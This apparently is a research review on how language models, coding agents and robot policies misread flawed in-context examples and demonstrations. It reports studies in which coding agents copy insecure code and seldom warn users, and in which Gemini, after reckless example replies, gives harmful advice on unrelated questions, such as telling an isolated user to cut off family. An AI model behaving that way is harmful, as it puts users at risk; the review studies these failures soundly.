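*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, than when it contained good code. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The gap grew with model size, as we would expect if larger models are better at predicting what a careless programmer writes next.

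The paper counts this as misalignment rather than inability, because Codex could write better code and could presumably learn to tell when a user wanted it. It also considers another explanation, that buggy prompts confuse the model because they are unfamiliar. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, since the public code Codex learned from contains many such bugs.

Other experiments show that a model can fail on buggy code without imitating the bugs. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), small models had to finish programs that contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, they succeeded 41% to 55% of the time with clean code and 0.5% to 3% with flawed code, which was worse than the 4% to 9% they achieved with no partial code. They often wrote the same ending for the flawed code as for the clean code, which may give the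 wrong result if, for example, a loop now counts down instead of up.

A model can also reproduce a bug that is not in its prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models only the code that came before each of 546 known bugs in Java projects. The models wrote a correct next line about as often as a buggy one, and 44% of their bugs matched the historical bug exactly. The models may have memorised these bugs, or programmers and models may be prone to the same mistakes. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) gives some support to memorisation, since models favoured bugs over fixes most strongly when their training data contained only the buggy version.

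In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied false examples in simpler tasks, such as judging sentiment. They swapped the labels consistently, for example by marking every positive review "negative". With 40 examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correct labels. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points. In tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the same wrong label that the examples used, so it was following the examples and not just guessing.

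The researchers then checked which answer GPT-J favoured at each layer. Accuracy rose through the early layers with both true and false examples, and diverged only around the middle layers. Switching off the later layers raised accuracy with swapped labels from 37% to 48%, and lowered accuracy with correct labels only from 66% to 64%. In two other models, the gain with swapped labels was less than 3 points. Removing five attention heads that copied false labels closed the accuracy gap between true and false examples by 39% on average.

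Halawi and his colleagues suspected that the model represents the right answer internally but gives the wrong one. But a model that correctly follows a swapped rule would also represent the right answer first, because it has to identify a review as positive before it can label it "negative". Consistently swapped labels are a valid instruction about how to use the words, so following them need not be an error. Rule-following can't be the whole explanation, though, because switching off the later layers also helped with random labels, which follow no rule.

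*In-Context Fixation* (2026) found a similar override in other models and argues that no Bayesian predictor would compute the correct answer and then discard it. But the Bayesian account concerns a model's final probabilities, not how the model computes them. The paper's more informative result came from examples labeled with a variety of nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", that fit no rule. The model still chose among those words instead of giving a sensible answer. It seems to have treated them as a list of permitted answers.

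### Mistakes earlier in a conversation

A conversation can contain unintended flawed examples, because the model's earlier replies stay in its input. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on prompts where the user had suggested a wrong answer or the model appeared to have given one. Performance fell by 38% on mathematical problems and 40% on coding. For problems that a model always solved on its own, the wrong answer supplied was a random number, and even these implausible errors could mislead the model.

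A user's wrong suggestion is still weak evidence about the answer, so a model may accept it without continuing anyone's character. The model may also be copying. Even when the earlier solution was correct, the models tended to repeat its approach and explore fewer alternatives, much like the agents that repeated their earlier attempts regardless of score.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which copying an old answer doesn't help. The prompt listed a number for each of many words, and at every turn the model had to add a new word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced some earlier totals with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models kept nearly perfect accuracy when the history was correct, but they also got worse as errors accumulated.

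The instructions and worked examples in this task were correct, so the wrong totals could not plausibly be read as a request for more wrong totals. The result is consistent with the model predicting more errors from an error-prone source, but the irregular history may also have confused it.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text, and because the models' reasoning at each turn did not refer back to earlier answers. Nam and colleagues provide some support for the role of training. They added artificial mistakes to the prompts during reinforcement learning, and performance after bad contexts was 43% to 60% better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

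*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that reasoning models, too, were less accurate after earlier mistakes. This is a correlation, and a hard problem could cause both the earlier and later mistakes.

The number of bad examples also matters. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), four or five worked examples with false reasoning or false answers made little difference, but 40 of them cut accuracy by nearly half.

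### Insecure code in recent agents

Coding agents based on recent models still copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again from a description. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included or lacked a safety check, such as one that stops a program reading past the end of its memory. The researchers then ran the program on an input known to crash it if the new code lacked the check.

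They used 20 such pairs of tasks and five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On average, the share of working, secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. Agents may have remembered some of these public projects, but memory alone can't explain the difference, because the task was identical in both versions.

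Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Asking agents to follow the project's style widened the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code to 39 to 55 points, depending on the model. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security in general, left a gap of 11 to 32 points. In a separate test with web applications, agents also benefited less from secure examples when warned not to copy bugs than when told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made them rely less on all existing code, good or bad.

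The web applications help test the character reading. If insecure code made an agent write like a careless programmer, any kind of flaw should lead to more flaws of every kind. But when the existing applications had only flaws that could not occur in the new one, the effects were small and inconsistent. Agents mainly reproduced the types of flaw they had seen. This is evidence against a general shift to a careless character, although a small shift could have gone unnoticed. Even flaws that could occur in the new application lowered the success rate by only 3.4 points on average when agents had no extra instructions.

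The agents might instead have taken the missing checks as evidence that some other part of the program does the checking. A programmer who sees several functions without a length check may reasonably conclude the same. Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, and the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time. So they were usually not convinced that the code was safe, at least once asked, though the question may have prompted a check that they had not made while writing.

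When asked separately why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project 76% of the time. This best fits the instruction reading, in which the agents treat existing code as a convention to follow. An explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of the actual cause, but the effect of asking for the project's style also supports this reading. The agents rarely volunteered a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in 12% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

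### Bad advice that spreads to other topics

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues reported in October 2025 that a few narrow examples of bad conduct in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the model's weights. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that telling a model to prioritize the context strengthened the effect.

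Liu and his colleagues tested whether the harmful text was enough to cause this, or whether the model also had to treat it as behaviour to continue. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports, presenting the same answers either as an assistant's replies or as documents to consult, and then asked it 64 other questions. A second model judged its responses, and human raters who did not know how the examples had been presented confirmed the pattern in a sample.

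With financial advice, 30.6% of Gemini's answers were misaligned after the example replies and 0.6% after the documents. With sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The difference was nearly as large on 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. For instance, Gemini advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home.

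In a further experiment, the researchers presented one set of financial answers in several ways.

| Presentation of the same harmful answers | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Example replies, with the next reply left open | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers marked as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers marked as case reports | 0.8% |
| Record of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
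| The same record, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The request alone did not produce misaligned answers, since there were none when the documents contained sound advice. Misalignment required both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

These results count against the evidence reading, because if Gemini had taken the reckless advice as information about what works, the documents should have influenced it too. It is harder to tell whether Gemini took the examples as an instruction or as a character to play. The rows with an explicit request may show only that Gemini follows instructions. The first row has no such request, but a user who gives eight replies and leaves space for a ninth is implicitly asking for another of the same kind.

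Another experiment supports the instruction reading, at least for Gemini. The researchers placed the harmful answers in what looked like real earlier turns of the conversation, which should be a very good sample of the assistant's character. Without a request to continue, at most 4.8% of later answers were misaligned. When the example replies were inside a single message, 53% to 68% of answers to the same questions were misaligned. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

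When asked to continue, Gemini followed harmful financial advice about as often when it appeared as Gemini's own earlier replies (52%) as when it appeared as the output of a software tool (45%). Grok 4.1 followed it 35% of the time when it appeared as Grok's own replies and 1% of the time when it appeared as tool output. Grok therefore seems to continue patterns in what look like its own replies, but not in text from a tool.

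Many models did not show the effect. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a short screening test, but with only 32 answers per condition, the test could have missed a true rate of several per cent. Adding examples did not always increase misalignment. For financial advice, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers was about 40% with two to eight examples and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The researchers varied the number of examples in only one set, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt may also have contributed to the drop.

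Research on training gives another reason to be careful about explaining misbehavior as the model adopting a character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a model trained on harmful data misbehaved most on prompts it represented as similar to that data before training. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the data and the harmfulness of the response averaged −0.73. Models that were told to play an evil character showed no such trend, so training seems to do something other than switch the model to a new persona. Examples in a prompt may work differently again, since Gemini's misalignment was almost as common on unrelated topics as on related ones.

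A model that can tell examples from evidence can also respond to a label saying which it has been given. Liu and colleagues added a system message, which has priority over the user's, telling Gemini to treat the harmful block as untrusted evidence, while the user's message still asked it to continue the pattern. The share of misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to zero in all four tests. Either the label or the higher priority of the instructions could explain the drop, because the system message changed both. The researchers did not test the message against attackers who adapt to it.

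## How robots misread demonstrations given in context

A robot given a recorded demonstration in its input usually gets no label showing which parts to copy. It has to work out the task from the camera images and arm movements, then perform it with the objects in different places. If it picks up the wrong cup, it may have misread the recording, or it may have aimed for the right cup and missed. Most robot experiments report a single success rate, which doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

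### A demonstration as the start of a sequence

ICRT, a robot policy from 2024, treats a demonstration much as a language model treats a prompt. A person first performs the task by steering the robot's arm remotely. At each moment, the system records a state s, made up of the camera images and the position of the gripper, and an action a, which is the gripper's next small movement. The recording forms the start of a sequence, and the robot's own attempt continues it:

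s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T, s′₁, a′₁, …, s′_t

The primes mark the robot's attempt. A transformer reads this sequence and predicts the next actions. The robot carries them out, and the cameras supply a new state. Because the policy's weights are fixed, it can learn which task to perform only from the demonstration and the scene in front of it.

Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, built on this design. They trained their policy on sequences that each joined several recordings of the same task. The first few recordings served as demonstrations, and the training objective included only the model's predictions for the rest. They tested the policy with objects in new positions, so replaying the demonstrated movements would not have worked.

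### Scenes that give the task away

Suppose that in every training recording with a red cup on the table, somebody moves that cup to the shelf. The current camera image then determines what to do, and the demonstration adds nothing. In symbols, the training data satisfy

p(a | s′, C) = p(a | s′),

where C is the demonstration. A policy that ignores C predicts these data as well as one that uses it, so training gives it no reason to look at the demonstration. By the definition of Lampinen and colleagues, such a task does not call for in-context learning at all. The flaw appears only when somebody puts the red cup on the table and demonstrates something else. Robotics researchers had already reported in 2023 that policies can fit to the context of a scene in this way.

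The remedy is to train robots in scenes that allow several tasks. Nguyen and colleagues collected 825 demonstrations of 15 tasks, which involved poking toys or moving objects into containers, and set up each starting scene so that more than one task was possible. If a toy lion and a toy hippo are both within reach, the robot can learn which one to poke only from the demonstration.

Swapping the demonstration shows whether a trained policy uses it. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulation with policies that normally watch a video of a person performing a task and then perform it. The study kept the robot's scene the same but replaced the video with one of an unrelated task. Success on the scene's original task fell from 67% to 0% for Diffusion Policy and from 81% to 30% for ACT, both common methods for learning robot movements.

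A policy that relied entirely on the video would have scored zero in this test, so in nearly a third of the trials ACT could complete the task from the scene alone. If the video shows someone scanning a pill bottle, and the robot's table holds plates and a rack but no bottle, putting the plates in the rack is a reasonable guess. But this result means that ACT's 81% partly reflects what it learned about the scenes.

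### A wrong aim or a weak grip

Nguyen and colleagues found a way to see which target a policy has chosen. Before each movement, their policy predicts five points in the camera image that trace the gripper's path from its current position to the end of the task. A separate vision model adds such paths to the demonstrations by locating the gripper in the recorded images. Suppose the robot has to put a tomato in a particular bowl. If the predicted path ends at a different bowl, the policy probably chose the wrong target. If the path is right but the tomato falls on the table, the arm failed to carry out the movement.

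The researchers examined 20 failed attempts at each of two tasks. When the task was to put a tomato in a grey bowl, the robot's path led to the wrong object or container in 40% of failures. When it was to poke a toy hippo, the path led to the wrong object in 45%. In the other failures, the path was correct, but the gripper missed the object, dropped it or put it in the wrong place. Execution errors were therefore more common than wrong paths in both samples, but with 20 failures per task, the true share of wrong paths could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. The policy failed to poke the hippo in 40% of its attempts in the main test, so if these failures are typical, it aimed at the wrong object in about 18% of those attempts.

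A policy may infer the task correctly but still predict a wrong path, for example because it misidentifies a potato as the tomato it needs. Even a correct path may not show which goal the policy inferred, because a path to the grey bowl fits both "use the grey bowl" and "use the bowl on the left". The predicted path may also not be what guides the arm, just as the rule a language model states may not be the one it uses. During training, the researchers hid a random share of the predicted paths so that the policy's movements would not depend on them too heavily.

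The success rates are better evidence that some failures came from misreading the demonstrations. The table covers 12 tasks not seen in training, with ten attempts at each. In the container tasks, the robot earned half a point if it picked up the object but didn't place it correctly.

| Policy | Poking | Moving into a container |
|---|---|---|
| ICRT, no paths | 48% | 23% |
| Paths for the robot's attempt only | 52% | 41% |
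| Paths for the attempt and in the demonstrations | 72% | 60% |

The policies in the last two rows both predict a path for their own arm and differ only in whether their demonstrations include paths. Adding paths to the demonstrations raised success by about 20 points on both kinds of task. The recordings without paths presumably contained the necessary information, since the vision model derived the paths from the same images, but the policy did not extract it. Part of the gain may come from better control, because a path also helps the policy relate positions in the image to movements.

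More demonstrations did not clearly help. On the tomato task, the full policy scored 55% to 65% with one demonstration, 70% with two and 65% with three. ICRT scored 30% to 40% with one, 35% with two and 45% with three. Each figure comes from ten attempts, so a single attempt could account for most of these differences. Nguyen and colleagues note that other robot studies have also found no clear gain from extra demonstrations, unlike studies of language models, but do not identify the cause.

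In theory, what demonstrations show should matter more than how many there are. As with the red cup, a person's choice is more informative when they could have picked up something else. The policy scored 55% after a demonstration without other objects and 65% after one with another object present. This difference is in the expected direction but amounts to only one extra success.

### Losing the place in a demonstration

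A robot can also know the goal and have a steady grip, but lose track of which step it has reached. The survey of in-context learning for robots by Huang, Li and colleagues describes a laundry study in which the errors included wrong folds. A robot could make this error by misreading the demonstration, or by knowing the correct sequence but miscounting the folds it has already made.

*RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps a robot to keep track of its progress. The policy has one memory for the demonstration, which stays fixed during an attempt, and another for what the robot has seen and done so far. Both memories are small sets of temporary weights, so this is not strictly in-context learning, but the policy faces the same problem. The table shows its success on five familiar tasks in simulation.

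| What the policy remembers | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither the demonstration nor its progress | 62% |
| The demonstration | 72% |
| Both, in one shared memory | 73% |
| Both, in separate memories read side by side | 82% |
| Both, with the progress memory refining what it reads from the demonstration | 90% |

The demonstration is the same in the last four rows, yet the failure rate falls from 28% to 10%. Most failures of the policy that remembered only the demonstration could therefore be fixed without more information about the task. Ma and colleagues suggest that new observations interfere with the stored demonstration when both share a memory. The progress memory also records the robot's recent movements, which may improve control directly.

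*Any2Act* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks progress differently. Its policy reads only about four seconds of the demonstration at a time. A program chooses this window by comparing the robot's current camera images with the recorded ones. If an object slips and lands back on the table, the scene resembles an earlier part of the recording, so the program moves the window back and the robot repeats the step.

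The researchers asked annotators to mark the matching moment in 1,000 pairs of recordings. The window contained that moment 86% of the time when the demonstration came from the same type of robot, 73% for videos of people and 53% for other types of robot. Success rates followed the same order, at 65%, 58% and about 50%. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that finding the matching moment is a major part of the difficulty with unfamiliar demonstrators. But other types of robot also have differently jointed arms, which makes their movements harder to use even when the window contains the right moment.

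### Demonstrations that contradict the instruction

Any2Act receives a written instruction along with the demonstration, so Ren and colleagues could test it with demonstrations that conflicted with the instruction. They used six tasks on a real two-armed robot, including pouring and taking out a book. The demonstration matched the instruction in one condition and differed from it in the other, for example by showing another object or another order of steps. The robot attempted each task 50 times in each condition.

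With matching demonstrations, the robot followed the instructed order in 96% of attempts and completed the task in 67%. With conflicting demonstrations, it completed the instructed task in only 24%. In two tasks where the order of steps was easy to confuse, it followed the instructed order in 14% and 32% of attempts.

The change in order is more informative than the drop in success, because a confused robot could fail in many ways. Clumsiness can't explain the change, since the same robot almost always got the order right when the demonstration showed the right order. The test also separates sources of information that normally agree. When the instruction, the scene and the demonstration all suggest the same task, success doesn't reveal which of them the policy used.

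In a second test, Ren and colleagues compared the policy's predicted arm movements with recorded ones. Five different demonstrations of the same task led to nearly the same average error, between 0.032 and 0.036 radians, or about two degrees per joint. Demonstrations of other tasks raised the error by 59%. The policy therefore responded to the task but was largely insensitive to which recording of it was shown, as we would expect if it had identified the task rather than copied the details of each recording.

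Neither test shows that following the demonstration was the right choice. If a person asks for the book first but shows the cup first, either the request or the demonstration could be the mistake. Training had already determined which one the robot would follow, because Ren and colleagues removed the instruction from a fifth of the training examples to keep the demonstration as the main description of the task. If a user attaches the wrong recording to the right request, the robot will therefore probably perform the task in the recording.

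### From the same motion to the same purpose

Even when it is clear which task to perform, the robot may lack the objects that the person used. A benchmark that Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026 has four levels, and the robot's scene differs more from the one in the video at each level. The last column gives the paper's example, in which a person makes tea with a tea bag.

| Level | The robot's scene | What the robot should reproduce | Tea example |
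|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same objects in the same places | The motion | Steep the tea bag |
| 1 | Same objects in new places | The end state | Steep the tea bag from its new place |
| 2 | Different objects of the same kind | The task | Steep loose leaves |
| 3 | An object of a different kind | The purpose | Mix matcha powder |

The robot isn't told the level. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 variants of nine models. They tested all 15 in simulation and four on real robots, where volunteers watched the attempts and judged whether they had succeeded. Five tasks were familiar from training and five were new. For the new tasks, the researchers also tested the models after fine-tuning them on ten robot demonstrations per task. The table averages over the models in each setting.

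| Setting | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots, familiar tasks | 54% | 55% | 54% | 39% |
| Real robots, new tasks after fine-tuning | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 62% | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| Simulation, new tasks after fine-tuning | 58% | 55% | 37% | 54% |

On real robots, average success is nearly flat until it drops at the last level. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a collapse and conclude that using a different kind of object for the same purpose is the decisive barrier. But the drop varied widely between models. After fine-tuning, XSkill, which had the highest success at the first three levels, fell from 56% to 29% between levels 2 and 3, which accounts for about two-thirds of the average drop, while ACT stayed at 33%.

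A failure to infer purposes also doesn't easily explain the simulation results, where success was no lower at the last level than at level 2. Zhou and colleagues attribute the dip at level 2 partly to having made the robot switch arms there. They explain that a robot in the simulator can often handle the substitute object with roughly the movement it has already learned, while a real substitute differs in weight, shape and how the robot has to grip it. If this explanation is correct, much of the drop on real robots comes from difficulty handling the new object, because the purpose is equally hard to infer in both settings.

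Success at the last level is ambiguous too. Each task has only one substitution, and for the familiar tasks the training data contained about 50 recordings of it. A policy can learn from these recordings to match a certain video with a certain action on the substitute, without learning why the substitute works.

The new tasks without fine-tuning are a better test of inference, and most attempts at them failed. In simulation, the best variant averaged 13% success and most stayed below 10%. Success rates were higher on real robots, where XSkill reached 33% after training on 45 other tasks and the two other models given the video reached 25% and 30%.

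The fourth model tested on real robots, π0.5, stayed at about 4%. It reads text, so instead of the video it received a caption that stated the person's purpose, the layout and each step. People checked every caption. The low score therefore can't come from a failure to infer the purpose from the video. Zhou and colleagues report that in these attempts the arm often trembled and the gripper closed too early or not at all.

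Later systems have improved much more on familiar tasks than on new ones. After training on all 50 tasks in the simulator, RoboDemo succeeded 85% of the time overall and 82% at the last level, compared with 68% for ACT at that level. On the five new tasks, RoboDemo averaged 11.5%, while Zero-WAM, which had much more training on paired videos of people and robots, averaged 22%. Most of RoboDemo's score on the new tasks came from folding a box, which it did 47.5% of the time. It averaged 2.5% on the other four.

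Ma and colleagues also replaced the human videos with robot recordings from the training data. A program chose each recording by comparing its instruction and opening image with those of the current task. The policy's success rate on familiar tasks was 90.0% with these recordings and 89.5% with human videos. The policy evidently does not need to interpret a person's behaviour to do well on these tasks, so its high score at the last level does not show that it can.

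After training on 10,000 hours of recordings, Any2Act succeeded 57.5% of the time on six new tasks that combined mostly familiar skills in new ways, given one demonstration and no fine-tuning. Its success rate was 32% with 2,000 hours of training recordings and 13% with 400. The tasks differ from those in the Imitator Game, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the trend suggests that robots fail at new tasks partly because they have too little training data.

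### Whether matcha is the right answer

At the last level, somebody had to decide what counts as the same purpose. A person who steeps a tea bag may want any hot drink, something with caffeine, or this particular tea for a guest who dislikes matcha. As with the candidate goals for the red cup, the recording fits all three, and they call for different actions only when the tea is gone. Matcha would then satisfy the first two goals but not the third. A robot that concluded that the person wanted that particular tea, found none and stopped would have acted sensibly, but the benchmark would record a failure.

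Other substitutions vary in how likely they are to miss the person's goal. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a person drives in a nail with a hammer, and the robot then has to do it with a stone. Few people would object, because the nail ends up in the same place. In another example, a person fills a cup from a teapot, and the robot then fills one from a tap. The cup is full in both cases, but the person may have wanted tea.

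The researchers recognised part of the problem and left out the last level for tasks where a substitution would be unsafe or poorly defined, such as pouring laboratory reagents or tearing open a package. For the rest, ten volunteers judged the real robots by comparing each attempt with the human video, without knowing the level. Several volunteers usually judged the same attempt on separate occasions, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Even high agreement would show only that the substitutions seem natural to onlookers, not that the person in the video would accept them.

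The video would have been better evidence if the person had reached past the matcha to get the tea bag next to it. An observer would then have reason to think that matcha was not an acceptable substitute.

### Watching what a person did

In *WatchAct*, a benchmark that Li, Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, the robot more often has to use a video as evidence about a situation than copy the actions in it. For example, a person points at an object and then at a drawer, and the robot should put the object in the drawer. In another task, the person takes several things out of a basket, and the robot has to put them back. Each of the 3,000 videos comes with a written instruction, so the robot has to fill in what the instruction leaves out rather than infer the whole task from the video.

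The benchmark scores understanding separately from movement. A model writes a plan using four kinds of step: pick, place, open and close. A program then works out what the plan would do to the objects and checks the result. Where the order matters, it instead compares the steps with the correct ones. No robot moves, so a poor grip can't lower the score. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of nine models, with four people who wrote plans from the same material.

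| Type of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant event | 41% | 97% |
| Repeating, reversing or using the order of events | 30% | 97% |
| Inferring unstated intent | 32% | 95% |
| Keeping track of changes to the scene | 41% | 98% |
| Overall | 36.8% | 97.1% |

A language model wrote the tasks before the researchers filmed people acting them out, so the correct answers were set before filming. Other people identified them 95% of the time even when the intent was unstated, so the material must contain enough evidence for someone with ordinary knowledge of human behaviour. The Imitator Game has no human comparison, because nobody asked people to choose an action in the robot's scene.

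The 32% doesn't by itself show that models are bad at inferring intentions, because Gemini did no better when it only had to reproduce the person's sequence of actions, which it managed 30% of the time. A model that often fails to report what happened will also fail to infer why, whether or not it understands people's motives. Within the intent category, Gemini was right 43% of the time when the video had to settle an ambiguous phrase, but only 18% when it had to interpret gestures, which is partly a problem of geometry because the model has to work out where a finger is pointing.

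Li and colleagues emphasise spatial reasoning and task length. GPT-5.4's plans succeeded less often, by 11 to 20 percentage points, when an instruction described positions from the person's point of view instead of the camera's. Success also fell from 37% for two-step plans to 7% for six-step plans. Accumulating errors can explain most of this drop. If each step independently had a 61% chance of being right, two-step plans would succeed 37% of the time and six-step plans 5%. Showing the model four images per second instead of one raised its overall score only from 31.5% to 34.5%, so missing frames were not the main problem.

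Executing the plans caused further failures. When Li and colleagues gave π0.5 the correct plans, it completed 21.5% of the tasks in simulation, compared with 16.3% when it used Gemini's plans. If planning and execution failed independently, the rate with Gemini's plans would be about 8%, so the tasks that the robot could perform tended to be ones that Gemini could also plan. Reporting only the 16.3% would have made Gemini's understanding look worse than it was, since more than twice that share of its plans were valid.

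OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is newer than any of the models in this comparison. In a September 2026 test on robot tasks, it succeeded 22.9% of the time, and giving it demonstrations did not raise that figure. The overall success rate does not show whether the model learned nothing from the demonstrations, did not need them to work out what to do, or interpreted them correctly but could not control the robot well enough to benefit.

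Any2Act offers some evidence that control is a large part of the difficulty. Ren and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to produce demonstrations in a simulator. The model received an instruction and one image, identified the objects and wrote a list of steps, while ordinary motion-planning software moved the simulated arm and retried failed steps. The real robot succeeded 59% of the time when it followed these demonstrations, compared with 65% for demonstrations people recorded on the robot itself. GPT-6 Astra can therefore turn a stated goal into workable steps if other software handles the movement. The experiment did not test whether it can infer an unstated goal from a demonstration, which would require scoring the object and destination it chooses before the arm moves.

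## How to make examples specify the intended task

A demonstrator can prevent many misreadings by choosing carefully what to show. In the cup scene, moving the red cup again adds no information if a colleague keeps handing it over. Even if the demonstrator picks the cup freely, it takes ten trips for "move a red cup" to reach a probability of 0.996. But if somebody takes the red cup away first, one more demonstration can distinguish all three goals, because each then calls for a different action. A demonstrator who wants only red cups on the shelf would move nothing. That could also mean they have stopped work, so it helps if they point at the remaining objects and shake their head.

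*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example with the concept "even number". Someone drawing even numbers at random is as likely to draw {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}, but a learner who sees only {2, 2, 2} will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

### How many tests a task needs

Suppose every test has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the blue cup belongs on the shelf. After n tests there are at most 2ⁿ patterns of answers, and the tests can't distinguish two goals that give the same pattern. Distinguishing k goals therefore takes at least log₂(k) tests, which is 3 for eight goals and about 10 for a thousand. A lucky answer can identify the goal sooner, but if the goals are equally likely, the average number of tests can't be lower than log₂(k).

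A test comes close to this limit only if it splits the candidates about evenly. Suppose the person has moved a small red plastic cup with a handle, and any combination of those five properties might matter. That makes 32 candidate goals. An otherwise identical cup without a handle halves the list whatever the answer, so five such objects, each lacking a different property, are enough to identify the goal. Another small red plastic cup with a handle would rule out nothing, and an object that lacks all five properties is also a poor test, because a "no" rules out only the goal of moving every object.

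When the goals are not equally likely, it helps to test the most likely one first. Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.5 for "move a cup", 0.3 for "move a red thing" and 0.2 for "move a red cup". Asking about the blue cup identifies the goal half the time, and asking about the red book identifies it in the remaining cases. This takes 1.5 questions on average, close to the minimum of 1.49 set by the entropy of the three probabilities. A demonstration can do better than a yes-or-no question if it has more than two possible outcomes, as it does when the red cup is removed.

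A program can also choose the examples. In active learning, it searches a pool of unlabelled cases for the one whose label would be most informative and asks the user to label it. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which a pretrained model's uncertainty was a good enough guide for finding examples that separate two correlated features. Choosing a new environment in inverse reinforcement learning follows the same logic.

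The counting argument assumes a learner that uses every answer in the examples. But text-davinci-002 kept sorting reviews by sentiment even when the examples ruled that out, so examples that logically specify a task may not be enough for a particular model to infer it.

### Showing a task and just doing it

People who know that someone is learning from them often choose informative examples without calculating anything. Ho and colleagues modelled this as a difference between doing a task and showing it. Someone who is doing a task chooses a course of action j with a probability P_do(j | R) that rises with its value under their reward function R. An observer can use Bayes' rule to work back from the action to P_obs(R | j). Someone who is showing the task chooses j for its effect on that observer:

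P_show(j | R) = P_obs(R | j)^α / Σ_j′ P_obs(R | j′)^α

At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the person more reliably picks whatever best reveals R. For example, someone who wants any cup on the shelf and is just doing the task takes the red and blue cups equally often. An observer would be certain of this goal after seeing the person take the blue cup, but would give it a probability of 0.42 after seeing them take the red one. With α = 1, someone showing the task therefore takes the blue cup 71% of the time.

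A learner that assumes it has a teacher replaces the usual likelihood with P_show:

P_learn(R | j) ∝ P_show(j | R) P(R)

A trip with the red cup is stronger evidence for "move a red cup" when the learner assumes the person is teaching, because a teacher with a broader goal would probably have picked something else. One trip raises the probability of that goal from 0.20 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 for a learner that assumes the person is just doing the task. After three trips, the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.67, respectively.

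Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. In one experiment, about 60 paid volunteers moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and half earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their route. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people entered from the side that best distinguished the goal from the others. People showing the goal to a partner did this in an average of 1.82 of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach it.

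In a second experiment, tiles of three colours were each either harmless or penalised, which made eight possible reward functions. A single walk could test several colours. People showing the task crossed more of the harmless colours than people doing it, stayed on them even when plain white tiles were available, and paced back and forth. They returned to an earlier position 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those doing the task. A standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning recovered the rewards more accurately from the routes meant for teaching, although it assumes nobody is teaching. Extra steps on harmless tiles carried no penalty in this game, so people might do less of this teaching when detours take effort.

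In a later paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues add that a pause, repetition or exaggeration gets its special meaning from a shared understanding that the person is communicating. A robot that only imitates movements lacks this understanding and may copy the pacing along with the task.

### Movements and plans that reveal the goal early

Robotics researchers have applied the same idea to a robot's movements. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call a movement predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. When two objects stand close together, reaching straight for one is predictable, but a curve that first bends away from the other is more legible.

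Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, calculate what an observer would infer from the path so far, from the start S to the current position Q:

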